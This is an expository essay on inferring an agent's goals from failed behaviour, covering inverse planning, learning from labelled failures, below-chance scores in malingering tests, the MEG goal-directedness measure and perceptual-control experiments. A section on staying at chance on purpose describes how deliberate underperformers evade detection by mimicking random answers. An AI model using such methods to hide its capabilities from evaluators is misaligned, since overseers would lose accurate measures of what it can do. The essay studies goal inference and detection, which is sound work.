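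In one of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' test cases, an agent in a maze can go for a red, a yellow or a blue gem. Some of the gems are behind locked doors, and each key works only once. The agent picks up a key, walks past the door to the red gem and unlocks the first door on the way to the blue one. It needed to collect two other keys first, and now it can never reach the blue gem. The program rules out the red gem when the agent passes that gem's door, and infers that the goal is the blue gem when the agent unlocks the first door on the way to it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that some earlier methods assume every goal is achievable, so they can't infer the goal after a failure like this.

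How far ahead an agent thinks can determine whether an action is evidence that it wants X or that it wants to avoid X. Suppose a mouse must pass through two gates in a row to reach some cheese, and it has one token, which opens one gate. It could instead use the token to open a side room containing two more tokens. A mouse that thinks far ahead knows that it can get the cheese by opening the side room first, and that spending the token at the first gate puts the cheese permanently out of reach. A mouse that thinks only one gate ahead expects to find the cheese behind the first gate. With β = log 2, a mouse that wants the cheese spends its token at the first gate with probability 0.2 if it thinks far ahead and 0.8 if it doesn't. For a mouse that avoids the cheese, these probabilities are reversed.

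Suppose we see a mouse spend its token at the first gate. If we assume that all mice think far ahead, the odds are 4 to 1 that it is avoiding the cheese. If we assume that three in four think only one gate ahead, the probability of this action is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65 for a mouse that wants the cheese and 0.35 for one that avoids it. The odds are then almost 2 to 1 that it wants the cheese. If half of all mice are short-sighted, the action is not evidence for either goal.

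In a pilot study by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, eight people judged an agent's goal at several points along ten paths, six of which were inefficient or failed. The program's judgments had a correlation of 0.89 with the people's average, compared with 0.51 for a Boltzmann model. The Boltzmann model matched people less well partly because it assumes that an agent is fairly likely to undo its own steps. When an agent turned back for a second key that only the blue gem required, people switched their guess to blue, but the Boltzmann model kept favouring yellow.

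The program was less clearly ahead at finding the true goal. After a quarter of each path in the gem maze, it ranked the right gem first 74% of the time, compared with 44% for a Boltzmann model that was given the paths in advance. After three quarters of the path, the program was still at 74%, while the Boltzmann model had reached 80%. Without the paths in advance, the Boltzmann model could not finish its calculations and was no better than guessing. The program got 79% right on paths produced by five human volunteers. But its accuracy depended on roughly correct assumptions about how the agent searched. In a task where agents stacked lettered blocks to spell words, it was 87% accurate when the agents used the search method it assumed, and 43% accurate when they used a cruder one.

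As with the aliens, every goal the program considered was to get something. An agent that wanted to keep the blue gem locked away might well have used up its key on the same door, and the program would have inferred that the agent wanted the gem.

### Failures that someone has labelled

Roboticists often have recordings of failed attempts at a task as well as successful ones. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure* (Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson, 2016) presents a method for learning from both. The designer lists features of behaviour that might matter, such as a robot being right next to a pedestrian. The learner gives each feature a weight in the reward function and adjusts the weights until each feature appears about as often in its own behaviour as in the successful demonstrations.

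The failures contribute a second weight for each feature, which the learner adds to the first:

w = (m − f) / λ,

where m is how often the feature occurs in the learner's current behaviour, f is how often it occurs in the failures, and λ is a number that controls how much the failures count. Suppose the robot in the failed runs spent an average of 5 steps next to the pedestrian, the learner currently spends 2, and λ is 10. The weight is then (2 − 5)/10 = −0.3, a penalty, which pushes the learner further from what the failed runs did. If the failures resemble the successes in some respect, such as heading for the right destination, the two weights do not cancel out, and the learner still copies the successes in that respect.

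In simulations and on data from a real robot, this method did better than a standard one that used only the successes, especially when there were few successes. But it doesn't work out which runs are failures, because it receives successes and failures as separate sets of data. Given the mouse's ten runs, it would learn to seek cheese if we labelled the three that ended at the cheese as successes, and to avoid cheese if we labelled the other seven as successes. In the second case, nothing in the method would reveal our mistake.

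The labels also describe the task, not necessarily what the demonstrator wanted. Shiarlis and colleagues suggest that people could produce failures on purpose in a simulator, since failing is often easier than succeeding. Someone who steers a simulated robot into a pedestrian to show what not to do intends the collision, even though the demonstration is labeled a failure.

Other methods need similar help. According to *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019), one earlier method required someone to label the failures and sort them into overshoots and undershoots. Two others could handle unlabelled failures, but only if most of the demonstrations were good, so they would not work for an agent that fails more often than it succeeds.

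*Learning from Failures* (2025) applies the idea to language models, to reconstruct the reward they got from human preferences in training. The method focuses on failures, which are pairs of answers that the reconstructed reward ranks wrongly or can barely separate. These are the observer's failures, not the agent's, so the method addresses a different problem despite its name.

### Learning the planner as well

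We might let a program learn the planner from data instead of choosing a particular bias in advance. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried this on simulated agents that had to reach good squares on a grid and avoid bad ones. Some were tempted by small rewards nearby, some misjudged the risk of slipping, and some planned only a few steps ahead.

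They used a neural network as the planner. It takes a map and a reward function and outputs a policy, and training adjusts the network until its policies match the demonstrator's. The program can then hold the network fixed and adjust the reward function until the policy matches the demonstrator's.

If the program learns how the demonstrator plans and what it wants at the same time, it can't rule out the negated pair, so Shah and colleagues had to make assumptions. They assumed that the demonstrator plans in the same way in similar environments, but that alone doesn't determine the sign of the reward. To determine it, they tried adding one of two assumptions. The first was that the demonstrator is close to optimal, so they started the network near an optimal planner. The second was that we already know what the demonstrator wants in some tasks, so the network can learn the planner from those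 and apply it to the rest.

These two assumptions can lead to opposite conclusions about a mouse with a crossed nose. If we assume the mouse is close to optimal, we will again conclude that it wants to avoid the cheese. But suppose we have also watched it look for water by smell when we knew it was thirsty, and it went the wrong way 80% of the time. A planner learned from the water runs would include the crossed nose, so we would correctly conclude that the mouse wants the cheese. This works only because the water runs, unlike runs with electric shocks, are affected by the same defect.

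Learning the planner could give better reward estimates than assuming the wrong bias. But the network was only an approximate planner, and its inaccuracy worsened the estimates much more than learning the biases improved them. For now, Shah and colleagues recommend something between learning everything from data and relying entirely on known biases.

### When the model of failure is wrong

An observer can be wrong about how noisy an agent is and still be right about what it wants. A Boltzmann-rational agent's choices depend only on β multiplied by the utilities. So if the mouse's parameter is β and the observer assumes that it is β′, the observer will infer utilities of

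(β / β′) · U.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this relation to show that misjudging a demonstrator's randomness only rescales the inferred reward. If the mouse's β is log 4 and the observer assumes log 2, the observer will infer that the cheese is worth +2 and its absence −2, instead of +1 and −1. A helper will still bring the cheese. But if the mouse's β is −log 2 and the observer still assumes log 2, the inferred rewards change sign, and the helper will take the cheese away.

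*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) and *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), both by Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate, study more generally what happens when the assumed model of behaviour is wrong. In the mouse example, suppose an observer has never thought of crossed noses and considers only the other three mice, with equal priors. After ten runs with seven moves away from the cheese, this observer gives avoidance a probability of 63%. After 100 runs with 70 moves away, the probability is 99.6%. If the mouse does have a crossed nose, the extra data has made the observer almost certain of the wrong goal.

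Checking the model's predictions wouldn't expose the error. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) likewise notes that if the assumed model of behaviour is wrong, it still implies a definite reward function, but that function may not be the agent's.

A richer model of how the agent fails can also produce more elaborate errors. Shah and colleagues describe a student who starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks and finishes late. The natural explanation is that the student underestimated the work and wanted to finish on time. But the student could also have overestimated the work and wanted to finish even later. An observer who blames hyperbolic discounting instead might conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing. A program trying to help might then delete the draft so that the student could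 write it again.

Inattention can make an agent seem to like something it dislikes. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) sets up a test in which a simulated agent with limited attention encounters ice patches, cones and parked cars. The comparison method assumes that the agent notices everything, but the reward function it infers can include a bonus for visiting ice patches. If the agent goes onto the ice because it hasn't noticed it, this method can infer that the agent likes ice, unless it attributes the behaviour to randomness or impatience.

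A good decision may look like a mistake when the observer can't see everything the decision-maker saw. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in records of decisions, for instance in healthcare, where missing observations may make the inferred rewards misleading. The method looks for the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the decisions optimal. If a mouse turns away from cheese, for example, the missing observation might be a cat. The method is useful if the decision-maker is an expert, but it assumes that apparent failures weren't failures.

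The failures of an agent that is still learning are more informative, because they become less frequent. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study how an observer could infer such an agent's reward function by watching it. They assume either that the agent has no regret, meaning roughly that in the long run it does as well on average as the best fixed policy, or that it approaches an optimal Boltzmann policy. They prove guarantees for some ways of inferring the reward and prove that no guarantee is possible for others.

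Suppose a mouse moves towards the cheese in 2 of its first 10 runs, 5 of the next 10 and 8 of the last 10. An observer who ignores the order would see 15 out of 30 and think the mouse is indifferent. But these results are about 47 times as likely if the mouse's probability of moving towards the cheese rises from 0.2 to 0.5 to 0.8 as they are if it stays at 0.5. If the observer assumes that the mouse is getting better at getting what it wants, they can infer that it wants the cheese. They need that assumption because a mouse that wants to avoid the cheese and is getting worse at it would produce the same results.

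## Doing worse than chance

Inverse planning needs a fairly detailed account of how an agent makes mistakes. Clinical psychologists have an older method whose only assumption about failure is that someone who lacks an ability will do about as well as someone who guesses. Suppose a man says he can't tell red from green, and an examiner shows him two squares a hundred times and asks him to point to the green one. If he is telling the truth, he should be right about 50 times. If he is right only 10 times, he must be telling the squares apart somehow, because reversing all his answers would make 90 of them right.

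The same reasoning applies to any agent that keeps missing X. Lack of ability should bring its score down to chance but no lower. To score reliably below chance, the agent needs information about how to get X, and the usual conclusion is that it is using this information to avoid X.

### Testing people who may be feigning

Physicians first used the method on patients who had lost a sense without apparent physical cause, a condition then called hysteria and now called conversion disorder. Slick (1996), in *The Victoria Symptom Validity Test*, traces it to Grosz and Zimmerman, who reported a three-choice test for hysterical blindness in 1965. Ten years later, Pankratz, Fausti and Peed tried the method on a young patient with a hearing loss who had repeatedly sought compensation. According to *A Bayesian Latent Group Analysis for Detecting Poor Effort*, this case helped spread the method. In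 1983 Pankratz adapted it for memory complaints, using two coloured lights and a distracting task that filled the 15 seconds before the patient had to answer.

In Slick's own test, the examinee studies a five-digit number for five seconds, waits in front of a blank screen for 5, 10 or 15 seconds, and then picks the number from a pair. In half of the 48 items, the two numbers have no digits in common, such as 10359 and 42768. In the other half, they differ only in the order of two neighbouring digits, such as 75219 and 75129. Someone who remembers nothing has to guess, and should get about 24 right.

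The binomial distribution shows whether a score is too low for guessing. If there are n questions with two possible answers each, the probability that a guesser gets k or fewer right is

P(k or fewer) = [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, k)] / 2ⁿ,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i questions to get right. For 35 right out of 100, this is about 0.002. (A guesser averages 50 with a standard deviation of 5, so 35 is three standard deviations too low.) With the customary threshold of 5%, a score of 41 or less counts as below chance.

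The 0.002 is the probability that someone who guessed every answer would score this low, not the probability that the examinee guessed. If 10,000 people guessed every answer, about 18 would score 35 or less.

The number of trials matters as well as the proportion. A mouse that moves towards the cheese in 3 of 10 runs isn't reliably below chance, because a mouse moving at random would do at least that badly 17% of the time. For 30 of 100 runs, the probability is 0.00004.

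A short test can still be enough if the score is extreme. *Effectiveness of the forced‐choice coin test for detecting malingering* (Tsuji, 2023) describes a theft suspect who was pretending to have an intellectual disability. Tsuji repeatedly showed him two sets of coins and asked which was worth more. He chose the wrong set every time in more than 10 trials, and a guesser has only about a 0.1% chance of getting even ten in a row wrong.

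Other cases are less clear. *Towards Solving the Riddle of Forgetting in Functional Amnesia* describes a patient who got 26, 15 and 23 right out of 50 on three parts of a memory test. Only the score of 15 is significantly below chance. If she guessed throughout, at least one of the three scores would be 15 or lower about 1% of the time, so guessing is unlikely but can't be ruled out.

### How often feigners fall below chance

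Most estimates come from experiments in which healthy people pretend to be impaired. Orthey, Vrij and colleagues (2019) summarise such studies in *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders*. They report that testing for below-chance scores identifies 40–60% of feigners and correctly classifies about 95% of people who perform genuinely.

In a pilot study, Slick told 20 students to fake brain damage for an insurance claim. Only 20% of them scored below chance on the harder-looking items at the 5% threshold, and 40% did at a 15% threshold. None of the healthy controls or the 10 patients with head injuries scored below chance at either threshold. On the whole test, the feigners averaged 30 right out of 48, which is above chance. They were evidently trying to do badly without getting everything wrong.

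Below-chance scores seem to be much rarer outside the laboratory, although nobody there knows for certain who is feigning. Williamson (2007), in *Neurocognitive impairment*, reports that 25–40% of people seeking compensation fail tests of this kind, but that very few of those who fail score significantly below chance. People can fail without scoring below chance because the pass marks are usually far above it. On the Test of Memory Malingering, which has 50 two-choice items, guessing would give a score of about 25, but examiners suspect feigning at 45 or less, according to *A Review of Approaches to Detecting Malingering in Forensic Contexts*. Setting a cut-off of 45 requires knowing how well people with real injuries do, so it relies on the model of failure that comparison with chance was meant to avoid.

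*Detection of Malingering on Raven's Standard Progressive Matrices*, a dissertation on two other tests, found below-chance responding the least helpful of the methods it compared. But *A Retrospective Analysis of Rates of Malingering in a Forensic Psychiatry Practice* (2025) calls such scores the best determinant of malingering. Both can be right, because below-chance scores can be rare and still be strong evidence of malingering when they occur.

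Examiners can catch more feigners by relaxing the threshold. Binder and Chafetz (2017), in *Determination of the smoking gun of intent*, argue for a threshold of 20% instead of 5%. On a test with 100 questions, a score of 45 would then count as below chance, but about 18% of pure guessers would score that low. So the proposal makes most sense if few honest patients have to guess. Slick's head-injured patients averaged 42 right out of 48, so they did not have to guess much.

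Below-chance scores are also more common when the questions look harder. Greve, Binder and Bianchini (2009), in *Rates of below-chance performance in forced-choice symptom validity tests*, compared three tests in 1,032 people undergoing forensic examinations. On two of the tests, the sections that seemed more difficult produced more below-chance scores. Giving several tests also produced more of them than giving one, but some of that increase would occur even if people were guessing, since a guesser has a 14% chance of falling below a 5% threshold at least once in three independent tests. Slick's feigners got an average of 19.5 of the 24 easy items right, but only 10.8 of the hard ones. Students trying their best got nearly all of both right, so the hard items mostly just looked hard.

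When questions are actually hard, feigners show the opposite pattern. Orthey and colleagues describe a test by Frederick and Foster with 100 questions about abstract figures, ranging from very easy to practically impossible. Honest examinees did worse as the questions got harder. Feigners did worse than chance on the easy questions and came closer to chance on the hard ones. This fits the reasoning about information, since nobody can deliberately avoid the correct answer without knowing which one it is.

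Even a very low score doesn't show that an examinee is lying. Grosz and Zimmerman warned that the method could not distinguish malingering from hysteria. A patient with hysterical blindness may sincerely believe that she can't see, while what she sees steers her away from the right answer. Williamson makes the same point about validity tests in general. About half of patients with psychogenic seizures (seizures caused by psychological factors rather than epilepsy) fail them, and he thinks most of these patients are probably not malingering.

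### A measure of goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) extend the comparison with chance to any agent and any utility function. They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may ascribe goals to a system to the extent that doing so helps us predict it. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better we can predict an agent's actions by assuming it optimises a utility function U than by assuming it acts at random.

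To avoid assuming that the agent is good at getting what it wants, they consider every average utility that some policy could achieve. For each one, they take the policy that achieves it while being as random as possible, which is the policy with maximum entropy. A mouse in the corridor can average anything from −1 to +1, and the most random policy for each average is a Boltzmann policy with the appropriate β. The goal-directedness of a policy π is then

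MEG_U(π) = max over β of E_π[ Σ ( log π_β(a | s) − log(1/k) ) ].

Here π_β(a | s) is the probability that the Boltzmann policy gives to action a in situation s (for example, when the cheese is on the left). The agent chooses among k actions, the sum runs over its decisions, and E_π is the average over what the agent actually does. MacDermott and colleagues prove that this version with β is equivalent to their general definition in Markov decision processes, where the next state depends only on the current state and action. If there are several decisions, the Boltzmann policy also depends on what each action leads to.

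The mouse that moves towards the cheese with probability 0.8 is their own example. The Boltzmann policy that predicts it best has β = log 2 and gives the right probability for each move. Its average log-probability is

0.8 · log 0.8 + 0.2 · log 0.2 = −0.50,

compared with log(1/2) = −0.69 for random choice. The mouse's MEG is therefore −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. If the mouse always moves towards the cheese, an infinite β predicts every move with certainty. The average log-probability is then 0 and the MEG is 0.69, the most that a single two-way choice allows. A mouse that moves at random scores 0.

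A simple algorithm finds the best β. It starts with some β, works out the corresponding Boltzmann policy, and compares that policy's average utility with the agent's. It raises β if the agent's average is higher and reduces β if the agent's average is lower. If β starts at 0 and the algorithm adds the whole difference each time, the first step takes β to 0.6, because the mouse averages 0.6 and the random policy averages 0. A Boltzmann mouse with this β averages about 0.54, so β rises to 0.66, then to 0.68, and so on towards log 2, about 0.69. Accuracy is a concave function of β, so it has only one peak. When U is unknown, a second algorithm adjusts the utility function as well, but it can get stuck on a lower peak, so its result is only a lower bound.

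MEG is closely related to the clinical test. For an examinee who is right 35% of the time, MEG is about 0.046 per question, or 4.57 over 100 questions. Since the exponential of 4.57 is about 97, the best Boltzmann policy makes a score of 35 out of 100 about 97 times as likely as guessing does.

### Restoring the sign

That calculation used the examinee's distance from chance and ignored its direction. The same thing happens with the mouse that moves towards the cheese with probability 0.2. If U is +1 for getting the cheese and −1 otherwise, the Boltzmann policy that best predicts this mouse has β = −log 2. Its average log-probability is again −0.50, so the mouse that stays away from the cheese gets the same score for wanting it, 0.19, as the mouse that goes after it.

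MacDermott and colleagues prove that MEG doesn't change when U is replaced by

a · U + b, for any a other than 0.

MEG stays the same when every utility is multiplied by a nonzero constant a and shifted by a constant b. A policy averages u under the old utility function if and only if it averages a · u + b under the new one, so the most random policy for each achievable average is the same as before, and so is the best prediction. This invariance is intentional, because doubling every utility shouldn't make an agent more goal-directed. But a can also be −1, which turns wanting the cheese into wanting to avoid it. Replacing β with −β cancels that sign change, and the search over β includes both values, so MEG gives both goals the same score.

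Sometimes an observer suspects that the mouse cares about the cheese but can't tell whether it wants the cheese or wants to avoid it. MacDermott and colleagues note that there are then effectively three utility functions to consider: one that favours cheese, one that favours its absence and one that is indifferent. The first two always get the same MEG score, so MEG can only separate them from the third.

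They discuss the problem in a footnote. An unsigned measure suits them because they want to know how likely it is that the agent's performance is an accident, and consistently terrible performance is no more of an accident than excellent performance. But they suggest that anyone who wants to count such an agent as negatively goal-directed could multiply MEG by the sign of

E_π[U] − E_random[U],

the agent's average utility minus that of the random policy. In the corridor the random policy averages 0, so the sign is that of the mouse's own average.

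| Probability of moving towards the cheese | Average utility if cheese is +1 | MEG | Signed MEG for getting the cheese | Signed MEG for avoiding the cheese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.69 | +0.69 | −0.69 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.19 | +0.19 | −0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | −0.6 | 0.19 | −0.19 | +0.19 |

The correction separates the two mice and takes almost no computation. But it only shows whether a mouse gets cheese more or less often than chance. To conclude that the mouse at 0.2 wants to avoid the cheese, we still have to assume that the mouse does better than chance by its own reward function.

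### Reversed beliefs

The mouse with a crossed nose violates that assumption. It wants the cheese, but gets a signed score of −0.19 for wanting it. The mouse has the information needed to score below chance, but reads it backwards.

A healthy mouse that wants the cheese can do even worse than chance. Suppose it always goes to the side where it last learned the cheese was, while the experimenter switches the cheese to the other side after each run. After the first run, the mouse is wrong every time. Similarly, someone who thinks the largest city is always the capital will choose Sydney over Canberra, Toronto over Ottawa and Istanbul over Ankara in a quiz, and would do better on average by tossing a coin.

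In some hearing tests, listeners pick the word they heard from a fixed list. *Chance-level hit rates in closed-set, forced-choice audiometry* treats a score below the lower limit for guessing on such a test as a possible sign of malingering or of a systematic technical or procedural error, such as two response buttons connected the wrong way round. On a memory test, an examinee who misunderstands the instructions and picks the new number instead of the old one would also score close to zero.

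Orthey and colleagues could rule out such errors in their experiment, in which students pretended to be red-green colour-blind. Afterwards, they asked the students to pick the green square honestly on 20 more trials, and nobody made a mistake. A clinician can also ask a patient to answer honestly, but a patient who is feigning has good reason to keep feigning.

### Staying at chance on purpose

Someone who understands the test can avoid a below-chance score by mixing right and wrong answers. According to Orthey and colleagues, about 40% of feigners report choosing wrong answers, 45–50% report trying to look random, and fewer than 5% follow the instructions. Those who succeed in looking random get the same score as a guesser, and a MEG of about 0, although they know every answer.

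It isn't hard to learn how the test works. *The effect of coaching on the simulated malingering of memory impairment* cites a survey in which 48% of American lawyers thought they should give clients information about psychological tests, and notes that plenty more information is available online. Slick describes an experiment by Frederick and colleagues in which tests caught 74% of coached feigners who were offered no money, but only 49% of those who could earn $20 by avoiding detection.

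People are not very good at imitating chance. They switch between two options about 60% of the time, compared with about 50% in a random sequence. The runs test counts these switches. In 100 answers there are 99 places to switch, so a guesser should switch about 50 times and a person faking randomness about 59 times, a difference of nearly two standard deviations. With only 20 answers, the difference is less than one standard deviation, so short tests usually miss the faking.

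Orthey and colleagues tried this on 73 students who were deliberately mixing their answers, and compared them with 10,000 simulated guessers. If we pick one student and one guesser at random, the number of right answers in the ordinary version of the test makes the student look more suspicious 53% of the time, which is not significantly better than a coin toss. The runs test does so 69% of the time.

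For about half of the students, the squares also varied in how faint they were. This should make no difference to someone who can't tell the colours apart, but a feigner might decide that even a colour-blind person would get the brightest squares right. For 28% of these students, the answers were significantly related to faintness, compared with 5% of the simulated guessers. But the runs test no longer worked reliably on this version.

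A feigner who secretly tossed a coin for each answer would defeat all of these checks. An agent that dislikes X for its own sake has less reason to do this, because it would still get X some of the time. A mouse that hates cheese, for example, would reach the cheese in half of its runs if it kept its success rate at 0.5. The agents with reason to stay at chance are mainly those that care more about what the observer concludes than about each occurrence of X, such as a person feigning for a large insurance claim.

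### What counts as chance

On a two-choice test, chance is 50% because the examiner designed it that way. Outside such tests, the chance level depends on how we count the options. Suppose a mouse in an open room moves towards the cheese 35% of the time. If we count two options, towards the cheese and not towards it, chance is 50% and the mouse's signed MEG is negative. If we count four directions, only one of which leads to the cheese, chance is 25% and the same behaviour gives a positive signed MEG.

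MacDermott and colleagues accept that their measure depends heavily on such choices, including whether the decisions and outcomes are binary or more fine-grained. They also warn that it wouldn't be very informative to measure how goal-directed a language model is with respect to the text it outputs, because any deterministic policy gets the maximum score with respect to its own actions. For an essay, it isn't clear what the random policy should be. It could produce random letters, random words or random grammatical sentences, and the choice would change which essays look worse than chance. An observer also can't calculate MEG by watching alone, because the calculation requires running other policies in the same environment.

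The sign for a whole utility function can also be misleading about a single outcome. One of MacDermott and colleagues' test environments is a 4-by-10 grid where the agent gets +10 in the goal square, −10 on cliff squares and −1 elsewhere, and wind sometimes pushes it towards the cliff. An agent that stayed on the side away from the cliff and never went near the goal would almost certainly do better than one that moved at random, which would often end up on the cliff. Its sign would be positive, even though it might be avoiding the goal as carefully as the cliff.

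The measure is also lower when an outcome is easy to achieve by accident, because success is then weaker evidence of trying. In the same grid, MacDermott and colleagues measured agents that behaved optimally for goal regions of different sizes. MEG with respect to the true reward fell from 37.8 when the goal was one square long to 18.9 when it was four squares long.

Most avoidance goals are very easy in this sense. Suppose the mouse in the room of 100 squares chooses where to stop. If it always chooses the one square it likes, its MEG is log 100, or about 4.6. If it dislikes one square and chooses at random among the other 99, its MEG is log(100/99), or about 0.01. It would have to miss the disliked square in 299 consecutive runs before the probability of doing so by chance fell below 5%.

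If chance practically never produces an outcome, we can't observe an agent producing it less often than chance would. A program printing random digits would get the first 1,000 digits of Chaitin's constant right about once in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ attempts. An agent that has never produced those digits is doing as well as chance, whether it wants to produce them or avoid them.

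## Changing the situation and watching the response

Suppose an agent has never produced the first 1,000 digits of Chaitin's constant, and someone hands it a book that contains them. The agent would presumably copy out the digits if it had been looking for them, but it might burn the book if it wanted to keep them from becoming known. An observer could not have predicted which it would do from its behavior before the book arrived.

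The participant in the 2014 discussion who called purpose easy to detect was defending experiments of this kind. An experimenter can interfere with something the agent may care about and see how it responds, while someone who only watches has to interpret whatever the agent happens to do. On this view, the remaining difficulties are practical rather than philosophical.

### The test for the controlled variable

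The method comes from perceptual control theory, which treats behaviour as an organism's way of keeping what it perceives close to what it wants to perceive. In *The Study of Living Control Systems*, the psychologist Richard Marken introduces it with a comparison William James made in 1890. Iron filings move towards a magnet much as Romeo moves towards Juliet. If we hold a card in front of the magnet, the filings stop at the card, whereas Romeo climbs over a wall or goes round it. Rosenblueth and colleagues had thought that heading for a goal was enough to make behaviour purposeful. Marken objects that the filings do that too, and only Romeo changes his actions to counteract whatever would keep him from his goal.

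In the simplest version, the agent compares what it perceives, p, with the value it wants, r, and acts in proportion to the difference:

a = G · (r − p).

What it perceives depends in turn on its action and on some outside disturbance d:

p = a + d.

(Marken's equations also include constants for how strongly the action affects the world and how the senses register the result. Both are 1 here.) Solving the two together gives

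p = (G · r + d) / (1 + G).

Suppose p is the distance in centimetres between a mouse and some cheese, the mouse wants it to be 0, and somebody pulls the cheese 10 cm further away. If G is 99, the distance settles at 0.1 cm, because the mouse has moved 9.9 cm after the cheese. If G is 0, the mouse does nothing and the distance stays at 10 cm. A good controller therefore hides the disturbance almost completely, and this is what the experimenter looks for:

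1. Guess a quantity that the mouse may be controlling, such as its distance from the cheese.
2. Disturb that quantity, for example by pulling the cheese a metre away on a string.
3. Work out what would happen if nothing resisted. Here, the distance would grow by a metre.
4. Compare this with what does happen. If the distance grows by only 5 cm, the guess survives. If it grows by the full metre, the mouse isn't controlling it.
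5. Repeat with other disturbances and rival guesses. Perhaps the mouse is following the string, or the hand that pulls it.

If the experimenter keeps moving the cheese about, a single number can sum up the comparison:

S = 1 − V_obs / V_exp,

where V_obs is the observed variance of the quantity and V_exp is the variance it would have if nothing resisted. S is close to 1 for a well-controlled quantity and close to 0 for one that the agent leaves alone. Related quantities can both score high. Someone who has to keep a rectangle the same size as a circle may be matching its area or its perimeter, and whichever it is, the other will stay fairly steady as well. The experimenter therefore has to look for the quantity with the highest S, and can never be sure that nobody will think of a better one.

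Moving the cheese both towards and away from a mouse can show whether the mouse wants the cheese or wants to avoid it. If we pull the cheese away, a mouse that wants it will follow. A mouse that only wants to be at least 2 metres from the cheese will stay where it is, but will back off if we push the cheese closer than that. A mouse that wants to be exactly 2 metres away will follow the cheese when we pull it away and back off when we push it closer.

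The test works much less well for an agent that wants something and fails to get it. With G at 0.1, a mouse that wants the cheese cancels only about 9% of each disturbance, and its S is about 0.17. An experimenter would probably conclude that it doesn't care about the cheese. The mouse that overcorrects and swings ever more widely around the cheese makes the distance vary more than if it did nothing, so its S is negative, like that of a mouse that runs away.

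### Doughnuts

The 2014 reply linked to a program that carries out the test on its user. In Marken's *The Test for the Controlled Variable*, three cartoon characters move around a screen as a stream of doughnuts comes towards them. The user's hand moves all three at once, and the program adds a different disturbance to each. The user picks one character and makes it dodge the doughnuts or bite them. An onlooker can't see which character the user has picked, but the program is supposed to identify it.

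It does this by computing the correlation between each character's movements and the disturbance to that character, and choosing the character with the lowest correlation. Suppose each character's position is h + d, where h is the position of the hand and d is that character's disturbance. To make the first character follow a path w, the user must move the hand so that h = w − d₁. The first character's position is then w, which doesn't depend on d₁, so its correlation with d₁ is about 0. The second character's position is w − d₁ + d₂, which still contains all of d₂. If w and the disturbances are independent and vary equally, the correlation is 1/√3, or about 0.58, for both the second and third characters.

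These figures are for a user who cancels the disturbance perfectly. If the user cancels half of it, the correlations are 0.45 for the chosen character and 0.67 for the others. If the user tries but cancels none of it, the correlation is 0.71 for all three, and the program can't identify the chosen character.

Another participant in the discussion tried the program and reported that it got 0 out of 3. This is only weak evidence against the test, since random guesses would get 0 out of 3 about 30% of the time. The person who posted the link replied that this version wasn't very well tuned, that it could need 10 or 20 seconds, and that the user had to play as well as possible. The last point matters most, because the original question was about agents that don't do well.

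The program also shows only which character the user is moving on purpose, not whether the user is trying to eat the doughnuts or dodge them. Eating and dodging require different paths w, but both are unrelated to d₁, so the correlation is about 0 in either case. To learn which the user is trying to do, an experimenter would have to disturb the gap between the character and a doughnut, by making the doughnut swerve towards the character at the last moment. A user who was dodging would move the character away, and one who was eating would let the doughnut reach it.

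### Control blindness

People who only watch are often wrong about what someone is controlling, a failure sometimes called control blindness. In *Observers fail to detect that behavior is the control of perception*, Mansell, Curtis and Zink (2019) tested 164 people in pairs of one actor and one observer. The actor had to keep a dot in the centre of a circle while a disturbance pushed it around. The disturbance was an inverted form of the word "hello" in cursive, so the hand movements that cancelled it wrote "hello" on the screen. Most observers concluded that the experimenters had told the actor to write "hello". The actors said they had been keeping the dot in the circle, and didn't know they had written anything. Three earlier studies also found that most observers missed what the actor was controlling.

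The word was an unusually tempting wrong answer, so people probably misjudge what someone is trying to do less often in daily life than they did in the experiment. The observers also had no chance to interfere. If one of them had changed the disturbance to an inverted "goodbye", the actor would have written "goodbye" and still kept the dot in the circle.

The same mistake can make an agent that wants something look as if it is avoiding it. Suppose a conveyor belt carries a mouse towards some cheese, and the mouse walks backwards just fast enough to stay half a metre from the cheese. Someone who watched the mouse's legs and didn't notice the belt would say it was running away. If the belt ran the other way, the mouse would walk towards the cheese to stay at the same distance.

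### Agents as things that would act differently

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) bases its definition of agency on experiments of this kind. It defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock may be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but it is not an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

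Their own example is also a mouse. It starts in the middle of three squares and chooses left or right. Because of some ice, it ends up where it chose to go with probability p = 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability

p·q + (1 − p)·(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.7,

and if it chooses left, with probability 0.3. The experimenter changes p and q, lets the mouse learn about the change over many trials, and sees what it now chooses. The table shows the best choice for a mouse that wants the cheese and for one that wants to avoid it.

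| Chance of going where it chose (p) | Chance that the cheese is on the right (q) | Best choice if it wants the cheese | Best choice if it wants to avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | right | left |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | left | right |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | left | right |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | right | left |

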